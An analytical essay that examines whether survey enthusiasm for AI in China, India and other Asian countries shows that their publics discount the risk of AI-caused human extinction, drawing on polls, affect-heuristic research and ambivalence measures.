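# Does optimism about AI's benefits mean that Asian publics discount the risk of human extinction?

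## The claim and what "discounting" could mean

For several years, public opinion surveys have found more enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI) in much of Asia, especially China and South-East Asia, than in North America and Europe. Over the same period, a number of AI researchers and company heads have warned that the technology could kill everyone. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent figures in industry and research, that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as preventing pandemics and nuclear war is. Some observers have concluded from the enthusiasm in Asia that publics there give this warning little weight.

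Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as an AI-enabled tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A person who fears such a tyranny but not extinction would worry about existential risk and still answer "no" to a survey question about extinction.

*Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows a clear regional contrast. Its figures on excitement come from the polling company Ipsos, which asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them excited. In the United States 38% agreed, compared with 77% in Malaysia, 79% in Thailand, 80% in Indonesia and, as the data visualisation site FlowingData noted, 84% in China. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 online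 adults under 75 in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Its published report does not include China; Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data separately.

### How observers get from excitement to extinction

In March 2026 the China correspondent Vivian Wang published The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). The article is mostly about optimism and jobs, although its headline reads like a question about extinction. A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, usually the end of humanity. The article opens with Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator that alarmed Hollywood and delighted many people in China. Wang then cites University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China, and only 35% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

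Wang offers several explanations for the gap. Chinese companies have built AI into everyday apps and mostly offer it for free. The government promotes it as an economic engine and reassures some parents by signalling that it keeps AI under strict control. After decades of fast modernisation, people are also used to technology improving their lives. She reports worries among Chinese people about copyright, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, and describes unemployment and inequality as dangers that are still remote for Chinese consumers. Extinction never comes up in The New York Times article. The closest references are a line under the headline about Western worry over "humanity in general" and a warning from Xi Jinping that AI must not "spiral out of control".

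Wang documents benefit optimism, the belief that AI will do much good, or more good than harm. At least one reader went further on the day of publication. In a post titled *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blogger quoted the survey figures and found them unsurprising, calling AI doom "a projective fantasy". The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, later stretched the claim from China to the East by running the article as *The East-West AI divide* (2026), although China is the only Eastern country in it.

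The inference appears in a comment under *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk. One reader had said that rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is a bad idea, and wondered whether ordinary Chinese people see AI the opposite way to Americans. The commenter replied that they do, and that Chinese people and "Asians in general, with the exception of Japan" are "far less concerned". The main evidence was a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of Chinese respondents said that AI products excite them and 15% disagreed, compared with 34% and 55% in the United States. The commenter added that 62% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their jobs, and that elite Chinese students also see mostly positive effects.

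The commenter doesn't specify what people are less concerned about. In an exchange about superintelligence, readers will naturally assume it is superintelligence, but the poll figures are about products and jobs. The remark shows how quickly a figure about excitement can be mistaken for a finding about extinction risk, though it would be unfair to make too much of a passing comment from someone who admitted to knowing little about Chinese culture.

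A second New York Times article, by Lily Kuo, comes closer to the claim. The Straits Times in Singapore ran it as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), with a main photo caption that described doomsday warnings as feeling "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. Kuo begins by contrasting computer scientists in Silicon Valley, who have nightmares about an AI that humans cannot stop, with Beijing, which could pull the plug, black out the internet and round up whoever was responsible. If people in China do reason this way, their calm comes from confidence in the state's power to switch a machine off. Someone could have or lack that confidence regardless of how much they like AI products.

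### The steps of the inference

Written out in full, the argument has four steps, and each one rests on a premise that its users rarely state.

1. Most people in country X expect benefits from AI. The evidence is that they call AI products exciting, or agree that the benefits outweigh the risks. This assumes that enthusiasm for products already on sale reflects a judgement about AI as a whole, including much more powerful systems that do not exist yet. It also assumes that "agree" means the same thing in Jakarta as in Chicago.
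2. So most people in X see little danger in AI. This assumes that hope and fear are the two ends of one scale, so that more of the first leaves less room for the second.
3. So most people in X see little danger of extinction. This assumes that respondents had extinction in mind among the dangers, or at least that fear of extinction rises and falls with more ordinary fears, such as losing a job.
4. So people in X discount extinction risk. This assumes that "seeing little danger" is the same thing as discounting. And because the claim is nearly always a comparison with the West, it assumes that Americans and Europeans do not discount the risk just as heavily.

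Some survey questions are worded as if hope and concern about AI lay on a single scale. The Melbourne and KPMG item is a balance question, which makes people weigh benefits against risks in a single answer. Pew Research Center (2025) also used a balance question, asking people in India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and other countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. People with strong hopes and strong fears have to choose "equally", as do people with only faint hopes and fears. Ipsos avoids this problem by covering excitement and nervousness in separate statements.

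None of these is a direct extinction question, meaning one that mentions human extinction or a threat to the human race from AI. Anyone who reads them as evidence of views on extinction is treating them as proxy questions, which stand in for a question the interviewer did not ask. Proxy questions can provide good evidence, depending on how closely the answers to them track those views. The argument relies on its second and third premises to establish that connection.

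The word "doomers" also suggests a shorter argument for the same conclusion: hardly anyone in China is heard predicting doom, so hardly anyone believes in it. This assumes that people say in public what they think. Yaqiu Wang (2026) rejects that assumption in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* and attributes the silence to "control, not consent". Vivian Wang's own reporting in The New York Times partly supports her. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, state media have likened worried taxi drivers to the Luddites, and China allows no independent unions, which in the West are among AI's loudest critics. Silence in such a setting is weak evidence about opinion in either direction, and anonymous survey answers are better evidence if the question is the right one.

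### Three things "discounting" could mean

Discounting extinction risk means giving it little weight. A person can do that by thinking it unlikely, by not worrying about it, or by ranking it below other problems, and each of these needs its own survey question.

| Sense of discounting | A question that would measure it | An answer that would count as discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" | A number at or near zero |
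| Little worry | "How worried are you, if at all, that AI could cause the death of all humans?" | "Not very worried" or "not at all worried" |
| Low priority | "Rank these dangers by how hard governments should work to prevent them: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, human extinction from AI." | AI in last place |

How likely people think extinction is need not match how much they worry about it or how high a priority they give it. A fatalist may put the chance at 20% and not worry, because they think nobody can prevent it, while an anxious parent may put it at one in a thousand and think about it every night. A person who takes a 5% chance seriously may still want governments to deal with climate change first, because it is already causing damage.

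American polling gives some idea of how much the distinction matters. In June 2023 Elsey and Moss, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, polled 2,503 American adults and asked separately how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction by 2100, how worried they were about AI's negative effects, and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. The worry question covered negative effects in general, so it doesn't fully answer the second question in the table. Of those polled, 59% agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. The think tank then asked people who disagreed for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common theme, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other problems matter more, often with climate change as the example. A smaller group, 23%, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction at all, according to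 the summary in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*.

The two groups may overlap, since a person can think extinction unlikely and climate change more pressing. Still, an analyst who took every "disagree" as disbelief in the danger would probably misread many people. An analyst could just as easily read too much into "agree". Respondents can call something a global priority without choosing it over anything else, and the same person might agree about nine other things, which is why the question in the table asks for a ranking.

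So "Asians discount extinction risk" is at least three claims, and the first could be true of a public while the third is false. People who make the claim usually don't specify which one they mean. "Far less concerned" suggests worry, while "remote" seems closer to probability.

### Why an optimist can be alarmed

A poll can count someone as an optimist about AI even if she takes the risk of extinction seriously. If she gives AI a 90% chance of bringing great benefit and a 10% chance of causing extinction, she can truthfully say that it excites her and that she expects good rather than harm, because good is nine times as likely. She may also be terrified, with reason, since a 10% chance that all of the world's roughly eight billion people die is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Her neighbour, who thinks extinction is impossible but expects AI to take his job and fill the internet with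 rubbish, would count as a pessimist in the same poll.

The example shows that the two views are compatible. It does not show that many people hold both, and there is one kind of respondent for whom the inference does work. Write *p* for the chance of extinction that she has in mind, *B* for the value she puts on AI's benefits, and *L* for the loss she attaches to extinction. If she multiplies each outcome by its chance, she will say that the benefits outweigh the risks only when

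(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose she thinks extinction is 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Then the pollster can infer from her "yes" that she puts the chance of extinction below 1%, so she does discount it in the sense of finding it improbable. The woman with the 10% estimate would have to answer "no" unless she thought extinction was less than nine times as bad as the benefits are good.

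This only works if people do the calculation and include extinction in it. A respondent who considers only the most likely outcome will say that benefits outweigh risks whenever *p* is below one half. One who is thinking about a translation app will say so whatever *p* is. Agreement with the Ipsos statement about excitement is even less informative, because people can agree with it without weighing benefits against risks.

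### Which Asia?

Ipsos' 2025 figures seem to vary too much between Asian countries to describe a single public, although its press release about the following year's survey, *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026), treats the continent as one. The table gives the share of 2025 respondents who agreed with each of three statements.

| Country | AI products make me excited | They have more benefits than drawbacks | I have a good understanding of what AI is |
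|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| South Korea | 69% | 67% | 70% |
| India | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Japan | 46% | 48% | 41% |
| United States | 38% | 42% | 66% |

Japan's level of excitement about AI is close to that of Spain and Germany, both at 45%, and far below Indonesia's. Japan also ranked last of all 30 countries on understanding of AI. Ipsos called it "a bit of an outlier: neither excited nor nervous", and the LessWrong commenter was right to make an exception of it. The inference from optimism to discounting risk barely applies to Japan, because there is little optimism there. India is enthusiastic, but Stanford HAI reports that nervousness rose faster there between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed, so the weakest part of the inference for India is the idea that hope crowds out fear.

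### Three positions on the inference

One position is that people who expect much good from AI tend to fear it less in every respect, including extinction. On this view, the gap between Asian and Western answers about AI's benefits is fair evidence that Asian publics fear extinction less, even where no pollster has asked about it.

Others hold that hope and fear are separate judgements. Many people feel both strongly about the same thing, which is called ambivalence, so a public that is excited about AI may also be frightened of it. On this view, the excitement figures are almost no evidence of whether people discount the risk of extinction.

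The remaining position is that we cannot use national averages on proxy questions to decide between the other two, because averages do not show whether the same people are both excited and afraid.

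## The case that optimism signals low concern

Most people who answer a survey about AI have never studied it, and they spend only a few seconds on each question. Psychologists who study risk have long suspected that such people judge both the benefits and the dangers of a technology by their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, calls it safe as well as useful. If people judge AI in the same way, then a man in Jakarta's excitement about AI is also some evidence of how dangerous he thinks it is. The inference from optimism to discounting extinction risk depends on such a link.

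### How liking something makes it look safer

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. The study probably offers less support for an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit than later researchers often suggest when they cite it as an early example. In such a relation, the more useful something looks, the less dangerous it looks. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American adults, 42 of whom rated only benefits and 33 only risks. Differences in average benefit accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in average risk, and they report that the 1978 team found no significant relation either.

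Each person gave the least risky or least beneficial item a 10 and scored the others relative to it. Vaccinations (benefit 70, risk 20) and smoking (13 and 56) fit the inverse pattern well. But people rated nuclear power (58 and 64) and fire fighting (59 and 56) as both useful and dangerous, and food colouring (17 and 17) as neither. Because of items like these, the pattern did not hold across the whole list.

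Better evidence came when the same people rated both risk and benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the relation in two ways and concluded that it was robust. They traced it to each person's overall evaluation of an activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. This is odd, because actual risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. A useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but a dangerous and useless one is unlikely to stay legal.

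It was still possible that people asked about benefits subtracted the risks and reported the balance, and did the reverse when asked about risks. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether people instead consult their feelings first and derive both ratings from them. Psychologists call the good or bad feeling a person attaches to something "affect", and a heuristic is a mental short cut.

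In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Careful subtraction takes time, so hurrying should weaken the inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings if people are subtracting, and strengthen it if they are going by feeling. The team calculated the correlation between the two ratings for each item, on a scale from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they are unrelated, to 1. The average correlation across the 23 items was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

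This helps the case, since answering an online survey about AI is more like the hurried condition than like careful reflection. It also suggests that the relation depends on how people answer and might shrink considerably if interviewers gave them time to think.

The second experiment tests the inference more directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated everything again. The paragraph praising nuclear power, for instance, mentioned independence from oil imports and an almost unlimited supply, but not safety. A reader who judged risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change their rating of the one the paragraph didn't discuss.

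On average, students who read a paragraph meant to change their rating of a technology's risk or benefit changed the other rating too. After a paragraph about nuclear power's good safety record, its perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and its perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of technology and paragraph, the average change in the targeted rating had a correlation of −0.75 with the average change in the other. Individual responses were much less consistent. The untargeted rating moved in the predicted direction in 34% of trials, did not change in 44% and moved in the opposite direction in 22%. Even when a paragraph had its intended effect on the targeted rating, the other changed as predicted only 45% of the time.

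*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample, 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and found the same pattern in the averages. The table gives the average change in the rating that the paragraph did not address.

| What people read about | Change in the other rating, in points on a ten-point scale |
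|---|---|
| High benefits | Perceived risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Perceived risk fell by 0.14 |
| High risks | Perceived benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Perceived benefit rose by 0.74 |

The top row is the best experimental support for inferring low concern from optimism. People who read only good news about a technology's benefits came to think it less dangerous. People in China may have had years of similar good news from the state and from AI companies. But 0.62 points after one paragraph is a modest change, and nobody knows whether repeated exposure would produce a large one or whether the effect would level off.

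The "low benefits" row complicates comparisons between Asia and the West. If a single feeling governed both ratings, people who learned that a technology was not much use should have thought it more dangerous, but they did not. So even if enthusiasm in Asia indicates calm, a lack of it in America or Germany need not indicate alarm, since an American may simply think that AI products are not very good.

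Efendic and colleagues note that neither their experiment nor the original one proves that feelings caused the effect. Participants might have reasoned their way to the second rating, for example by assuming that engineers take more care over a technology that matters. This distinction is unimportant for natural gas but important for extinction. A good feeling about AI could influence everything a person thinks about it, including whether it might kill everyone, whereas a reason for thinking that today's chatbots are safe would reduce concern about extinction only if it applied to that risk too.

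### A correlation across topics is not a correlation across people

Researchers use "inverse relation" for two different findings, and only one supports inferring low concern from optimism. Suppose Asha and Ben rate three uses of AI from 1 to 10.

| Use of AI | Asha's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Benefit 10, risk 2 | Benefit 9, risk 1 |
| Choosing whom to hire | Benefit 6, risk 6 | Benefit 5, risk 5 |
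| Weapons | Benefit 2, risk 10 | Benefit 1, risk 9 |

Asha and Ben both think the riskier uses of AI are less beneficial, so the correlation between perceived risk and benefit across uses is perfectly negative. But across people the correlation is positive, because Asha sees both more benefit and more risk than Ben in every use. A pollster who knew only that Asha was more hopeful, and had read that perceived risk and benefit are inversely related, would wrongly conclude that she was less worried.

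Observers who infer low concern from optimism assume that people who expect more from AI fear it less. A correlation across topics cannot show this, because it may only reflect agreement that some uses of AI, such as translation, are better than others, such as weapons.

The two comparisons can give very different results. When Finucane and colleagues averaged the ratings of 26 unhurried students and compared the 23 items with one another, the correlation was −0.75, but when they compared the same students with one another on each item, it averaged −0.12. Quoting the first figure in support of the inference would make the case look far stronger than it is.

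### What people in China and Germany thought of 71 AI futures

For AI, at least one measurement of the right kind includes people from an Asian country. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, from creating jobs to having its own consciousness. Each participant saw a random 15 and rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was good or bad overall. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

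The researchers recruited 60 people from China and 52 from Germany through friends, colleagues and relatives. Most had a university degree, and the median ages were 28 and 25. Neither group represents its country, so the averages below suggest only what educated young people in the researchers' circles think.

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Average risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
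| Average benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Average overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 |
| Correlation across people between risk and benefit | −0.50 | −0.34 |

This is roughly the picture that the case predicts. The Chinese participants saw more benefit and less risk than the Germans did, and within each group the people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. (The difference in likelihood was not statistically significant.)

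The samples are small, so the correlations are rough. By the usual formula, a correlation of −0.50 in a sample of 60 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and −0.7. The German correlation just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and it is too close to the Chinese one to show that the relation is stronger in China. Because the statements were chosen at random, a participant who drew crime and surveillance would also give higher risk ratings and lower benefit ratings than one who drew medicine and jobs, regardless of temperament. Some of the correlation across people therefore reflects the correlation across topics, though this effect is probably small because each participant rated 15 statements.

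Brauner and colleagues also measured how strongly a statement's risk and benefit predicted its overall value. For the Chinese participants, the two counted about equally, with weights of −0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit. For the Germans, benefit (0.72) counted about twice as much as risk (−0.34). These weights compare topics, so they cannot show whether optimists are less afraid, but they make it harder to portray the Chinese participants as too enthusiastic to consider danger.

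The strongest figure suggesting that optimism signals low concern comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same 71 statements to 1,100 German adults, selected by a polling panel to resemble the population, and to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Members of the public who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30, which fits the idea that people rely on a general feeling when they know little about a subject. If the figure for the general public in South Korea or India is close to −0.64, optimism about AI is a fairly good clue to how much ordinary danger a person there sees in it. None of these studies includes a comparable sample of the public in either country.

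Earlier surveys that Brauner and colleagues review in their Germany-China study fit this case less well. In 2022, Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German ones, but found no such difference in fear of it. In 2019, Di Cui and Fang Wu found that Chinese people's media use was linked to how much benefit they saw in AI but not to how much risk. If good news about AI calmed people as the paragraph about nuclear power did, heavier media users should also have seen less risk.

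### The statement that AI destroys humanity

One of the 71 statements was that in ten years AI "destroys humanity". Both studies included it, so four groups of people rated it.

| Rating of "destroys humanity" | Chinese participants | German participants, same study | German public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −19.0 | −54.2 | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| Risk | 14.3 | −20.8 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
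| Benefit | −28.6 | −20.8 | −29.4 | −76.0 |
| Overall value | −4.8 | −37.5 | −43.4 | −80.8 |

In the two-country study, the Chinese participants were more optimistic than the Germans on every general measure, yet they thought the destruction of humanity less unlikely and gave it a higher risk rating. This appears to be the opposite of what we would expect if optimism signalled low concern.

This comparison is weak evidence because only about nine people in each country rated any one statement, and a larger German sample gives a different result. About 230 members of the German public rated the statement's likelihood at −19.8, almost the same as the Chinese participants did, but rated its risk much higher. The Chinese participants were therefore more worried than the smaller German group but, judging by the risk ratings, less worried than the larger one.

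The answers are also odd. Nobody would survive the destruction of humanity, so anyone who took the question literally should have given it the maximum personal risk. The German participants in the smaller study rated it below the midpoint, perhaps because they did not expect it to happen. The Chinese participants gave it an overall value of −4.8, which is close to neutral and hard to read as a considered opinion about the end of the human race.

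Responses to another statement suggest the opposite. The Chinese participants rated human loss of control over AI as much less likely than the Germans did (−37.0 against 0.0), and much less risky if it happened (6.7 against 70.4). This is what one would expect if optimism signalled low concern, and it matches the confidence in the off switch that Lily Kuo described in The New York Times, but it rests on just as few people. The two statements could be used to support contradictory headlines about Chinese attitudes to catastrophe.

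### How far a correlation of −0.4 goes

Suppose that the true correlation across people is −0.4. That lies between the figures for the Chinese and the German participants in the two-country study, and is close to the average for the hurried Australian students. Take 1,000 people whose ratings follow bell curves, and call the 500 who see the most benefit in AI the optimists. For a correlation *r*, the share of all 1,000 who are above the middle on both benefit and risk is

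1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π,

with the angle in radians. For *r* = −0.4 this comes to 0.25 − 0.065, or about 18.5%.

| | See more risk than the middle person | See less risk than the middle person |
|---|---|---|
| 500 optimists | 185 | 315 |
| 500 others | 315 | 185 |

If optimism and perceived risk were unrelated, every cell would hold 250 people, and half of the optimists would see less risk than the median person. Instead, 63% do, which is clearly more than half, but the other 37% see more risk. Even if the correlation were as strong as the German public's (−0.64), 28% of optimists would see more risk than the median person.

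The same method gives a rough estimate of how much a gap in optimism between countries should affect perceived risk. Ipsos' 2025 figures for excitement are 84% in China and 38% in the United States. If excitement follows a bell curve of the same width in both countries, the averages are about 1.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) apart. With a correlation of −0.4, average perceived risk would be 0.4 × 1.3, or about half a standard deviation, lower in China. So if 50% of Americans saw more than a certain amount of danger in AI, about 30% of Chinese people would too. The figure would be between 37% and 39% for South Korea, Singapore and India, and 47% for Japan.

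These estimates favor the inference from optimism to low concern, because they count excitement about products as perceived benefit and rest on the assumption that a relation among individuals also holds between countries. Even so, they imply that well over a third of South Koreans, Singaporeans and Indians see as much danger in AI as the more worried half of Americans. This would justify calling these publics "somewhat less concerned" but not "unconcerned".

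A correlation also doesn't show how worried people are overall. If every participant in the two-country study had rated every risk 30 points higher, the correlations would have been the same. Optimists may therefore be less worried than other people and still be very worried. To show that a public discounts a risk, a pollster has to measure how much weight people give it.

### From food preservatives to extinction

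Most research on the affect heuristic concerns hazards that people have lived with for decades. It is uncertain whether the heuristic applies to human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to learn from it. There are reasons to expect the effect to be stronger in this case, and reasons to expect it to be weaker.

The heuristic might grow stronger when the question is about extinction, because people have little else to go on. Someone asked about cars can think of accidents they have seen, but someone asked whether AI will end humanity has no such memories and may well rely on a feeling about AI instead. The hurried students relied on feeling more than the unhurried ones, and the German public's ratings of risk and benefit were more closely linked than the experts'. People answer a survey question about extinction quickly and with little knowledge, so on this argument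 the heuristic should operate at full strength.

The main reason for doubt is that a feeling attaches to a particular thing. The same natural gas that heats a house can explode, so one feeling about gas can shape how people rate both its benefits and its risks. With AI, a person can like a translation app and be horrified by the idea of a far more capable system without any inconsistency. The inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk would carry over only if people had one feeling about everything called "AI". Brauner and colleagues, whose German data contain the strongest correlation, think it entirely plausible for people to find a powerful AI system both highly beneficial and highly risky.

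Nuclear power is the closest test among familiar hazards, because people associate it with sudden mass death. In the study by Fox-Glassman and Weber, it scored highest of all 30 items on dread (a gut reaction of fear) and second highest on the potential to kill many people at once. Yet the people who rated benefits gave it 58, well above the average of 42. Among the students studied by Finucane and colleagues, the correlation across people between its perceived risk and benefit was −0.30 under time pressure and −0.07 without it, and neither figure was statistically significant. A single item with 54 raters can't settle the question, but the relation between perceived risk and benefit was no stronger than usual for the hazard with the largest possible disaster.

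The experiments with paragraphs have a similar limitation. They show that praise for nuclear power lowers its perceived risk, but a reader who lowers a general rating of "risk" by half a point may have changed their mind about leaks and not about meltdowns. A later experiment with headlines about AI comes closer to addressing the fear of human extinction.

Optimism is an even weaker guide to worry about extinction than to worry about AI's ordinary dangers. If people's ratings of AI's general risks have a correlation of 0.5 with their worry about extinction, and hope reduces this worry only by reducing those ratings, then the correlation between hope and worry about extinction is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. About 44% of the 500 optimists would then be more worried about extinction than the median person, compared with 56% of the others. Using optimism to guess whether someone worried about extinction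 would be right about 56% of the time. The figure of 0.5 is only a guess. Measuring it requires asking the same people both kinds of question, as a survey of Chinese students has done.

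## The case that hope and fear are separate judgements

A retired teacher in Seoul might think AI will never be able to do much, and so expect little benefit from it and no danger. Her daughter, a biologist, might expect it to cure most cancers within twenty years. The daughter is more optimistic about AI, but she may also be more worried about it, because a machine that can design a cure can probably design a virus as well.

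If AI's great benefits and great dangers both come from its power, people who take that power seriously should expect more of each. Several heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction while building the technology for the good they think it will do. If many people in Asia think similarly, their excitement is no reason to think they discount the risk of extinction.

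### Why expecting more from AI can mean fearing it more

This argument is compatible with the affect heuristic. Suppose that a person's expectations depend on two opinions: how powerful AI will become, and how much they like it. Belief in its power raises both ratings, while liking raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk:

perceived benefit = power + liking

perceived risk = power − liking

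Let *s* be the share of the variation in people's ratings that comes from disagreement about power. If people's views of AI's power have nothing to do with how much they like it, the correlation across people between perceived benefit and perceived risk is

2*s* − 1.

The correlation ranges from −1 when people differ only in liking (*s* = 0) to +1 when they differ only about power (*s* = 1). Brauner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 among the German public, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.18. On this model, liking accounts for most of the disagreement among Germans about AI's effects in general, as we would expect from the affect heuristic.

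For extinction, disagreement about AI's power could account for a much larger share of the variation. Someone can believe that AI will leak personal data or take some people's jobs without thinking it especially powerful, but to believe that it could kill everyone, they have to think it extremely powerful. If disagreement about power made up half of the variation, the correlation would be zero, and if it made up more than half, the optimists would be the more worried group. This is only a simple model, and nobody seems to have measured *s* for extinction, but it shows how optimism could predict one fear well and another not at all.

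Many Asian publics expect AI to change a great deal. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said in 2025 that it would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) puts the figure for India at 84% in the following year's survey, compared with a 32-country average of 66%. These answers may reflect a belief in AI's power, or they may only mean that people expect better apps, which would have no bearing on extinction.

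### How psychologists measure mixed feelings

Psychologists have long known that someone who chooses the middle of a single scale from "bad" to "good" may have strong mixed feelings or none. In *On the Ambivalence-Indifference Problem in Attitude Theory and Measurement* (1972), Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. People rate how good the good things about something are, ignoring the bad, and separately rate how bad the bad things are, ignoring the good.

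Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin (1995), in *Let's Not Be Indifferent About (Attitudinal) Ambivalence*, set out a way to turn the two ratings into a measure of ambivalence. With *P* for the positive rating and *N* for the negative one, ambivalence is

(*P* + *N*) / 2 − |*P* − *N*|.

The first part is the average strength of the two feelings, and the second is the gap between them, so only people who feel both strongly and about equally score high. The table applies the formula to four imaginary people who rate AI from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

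| Person | Positive rating | Negative rating | Ambivalence | Likely answer to "more excited or more concerned?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree enthusiast | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | More excited |
| Worried enthusiast | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | More excited |
| Torn | 4 | 4 | 4 | Equally |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equally |

A balance question, which asks whether people are more excited or more worried about AI, groups people who are torn with people who are indifferent. It also groups enthusiasts who are worried with those who aren't. The second problem matters more for the claim about Asia, because an observer who sees that both kinds of enthusiast answered "more excited" may conclude that neither is afraid.

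Thompson and colleagues also distinguish having two opposed views from feeling torn between them. A woman may think highly of AI at work and dread it when she reads the news, and never notice a conflict because the two thoughts rarely come to her together. She can therefore agree with a hopeful statement and, a minute later, with a fearful one without feeling that she has contradicted herself.

### How many people must feel both

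Ipsos measures excitement and nervousness with separate statements, a crude version of the split scale. It interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) reports that in India 79% agreed that AI products make them excited and 63% agreed that AI products make them nervous.

These two figures are enough to show that many Indian respondents said both. Out of every 100, 21 did not say that they were excited. Even if all 21 were nervous, that would account for only 21 of the 63 nervous people, and the other 42 would have to be among the excited. The general rule is that the overlap is at least

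excited + nervous − 100.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Both, at least | Share of the excited who are also nervous, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 38% | 49% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 19% | 31% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | 5% | 13% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | 3% | 8% |

More than half of the Indians who called AI products exciting also said that such products make them nervous. This seriously weakens the inference, at least in India and Thailand, that people who expect benefits from AI see little danger in it. Nearly 80% of the Indian respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, so about 42% or more must have agreed with this and also said they were nervous.

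The same calculation works for other pairs of answers. In South Korea, 74% were excited about AI and 55% expected it to make the job market worse, so at least 29% held both views.

The true overlap may be much larger than the minimum, up to the smaller of the two shares. It could be anywhere from 42% to 63% in India and from 5% to 40% in New Zealand, so the table does not show that mixed feelings are rarer in New Zealand than in Singapore. When the two shares add up to 100% or less, the minimum is zero, and we can't tell from the calculation whether anyone feels both. If half of a country is excited and half is nervous, they could be the same people or two separate groups. Excitement and nervousness are about equally common worldwide, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes them as "often felt by the same people", but gives no figure for how often.

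Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in India but only about 500 in each of Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, so sampling error alone could move the minimum for Singapore by roughly six points in either direction.

A harder objection is that some people agree with whatever statement they read, a habit known as acquiescence. They would appear ambivalent even if they had no feelings about AI. Each percentage point of such people in the sample lowers the minimum share who meant both answers by one point. If they made up 20% of the Indian sample, at least 22% would still have meant both answers, but the same share in Singapore would reduce the minimum there to zero. There is some reason to suspect acquiescence in India, where between 74% and 84% of respondents agreed with each of nine other statements about AI, from "I understand what it is" to the demand that companies disclose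 when they use it. Noticeably fewer said that AI made them nervous.

People can also sincerely agree with both statements without being very afraid. People starting a new job are often both excited and nervous, and they are nervous partly because they want it to go well. "Nervous" is a mild word, and the Ipsos question does not separate slight unease from dread.

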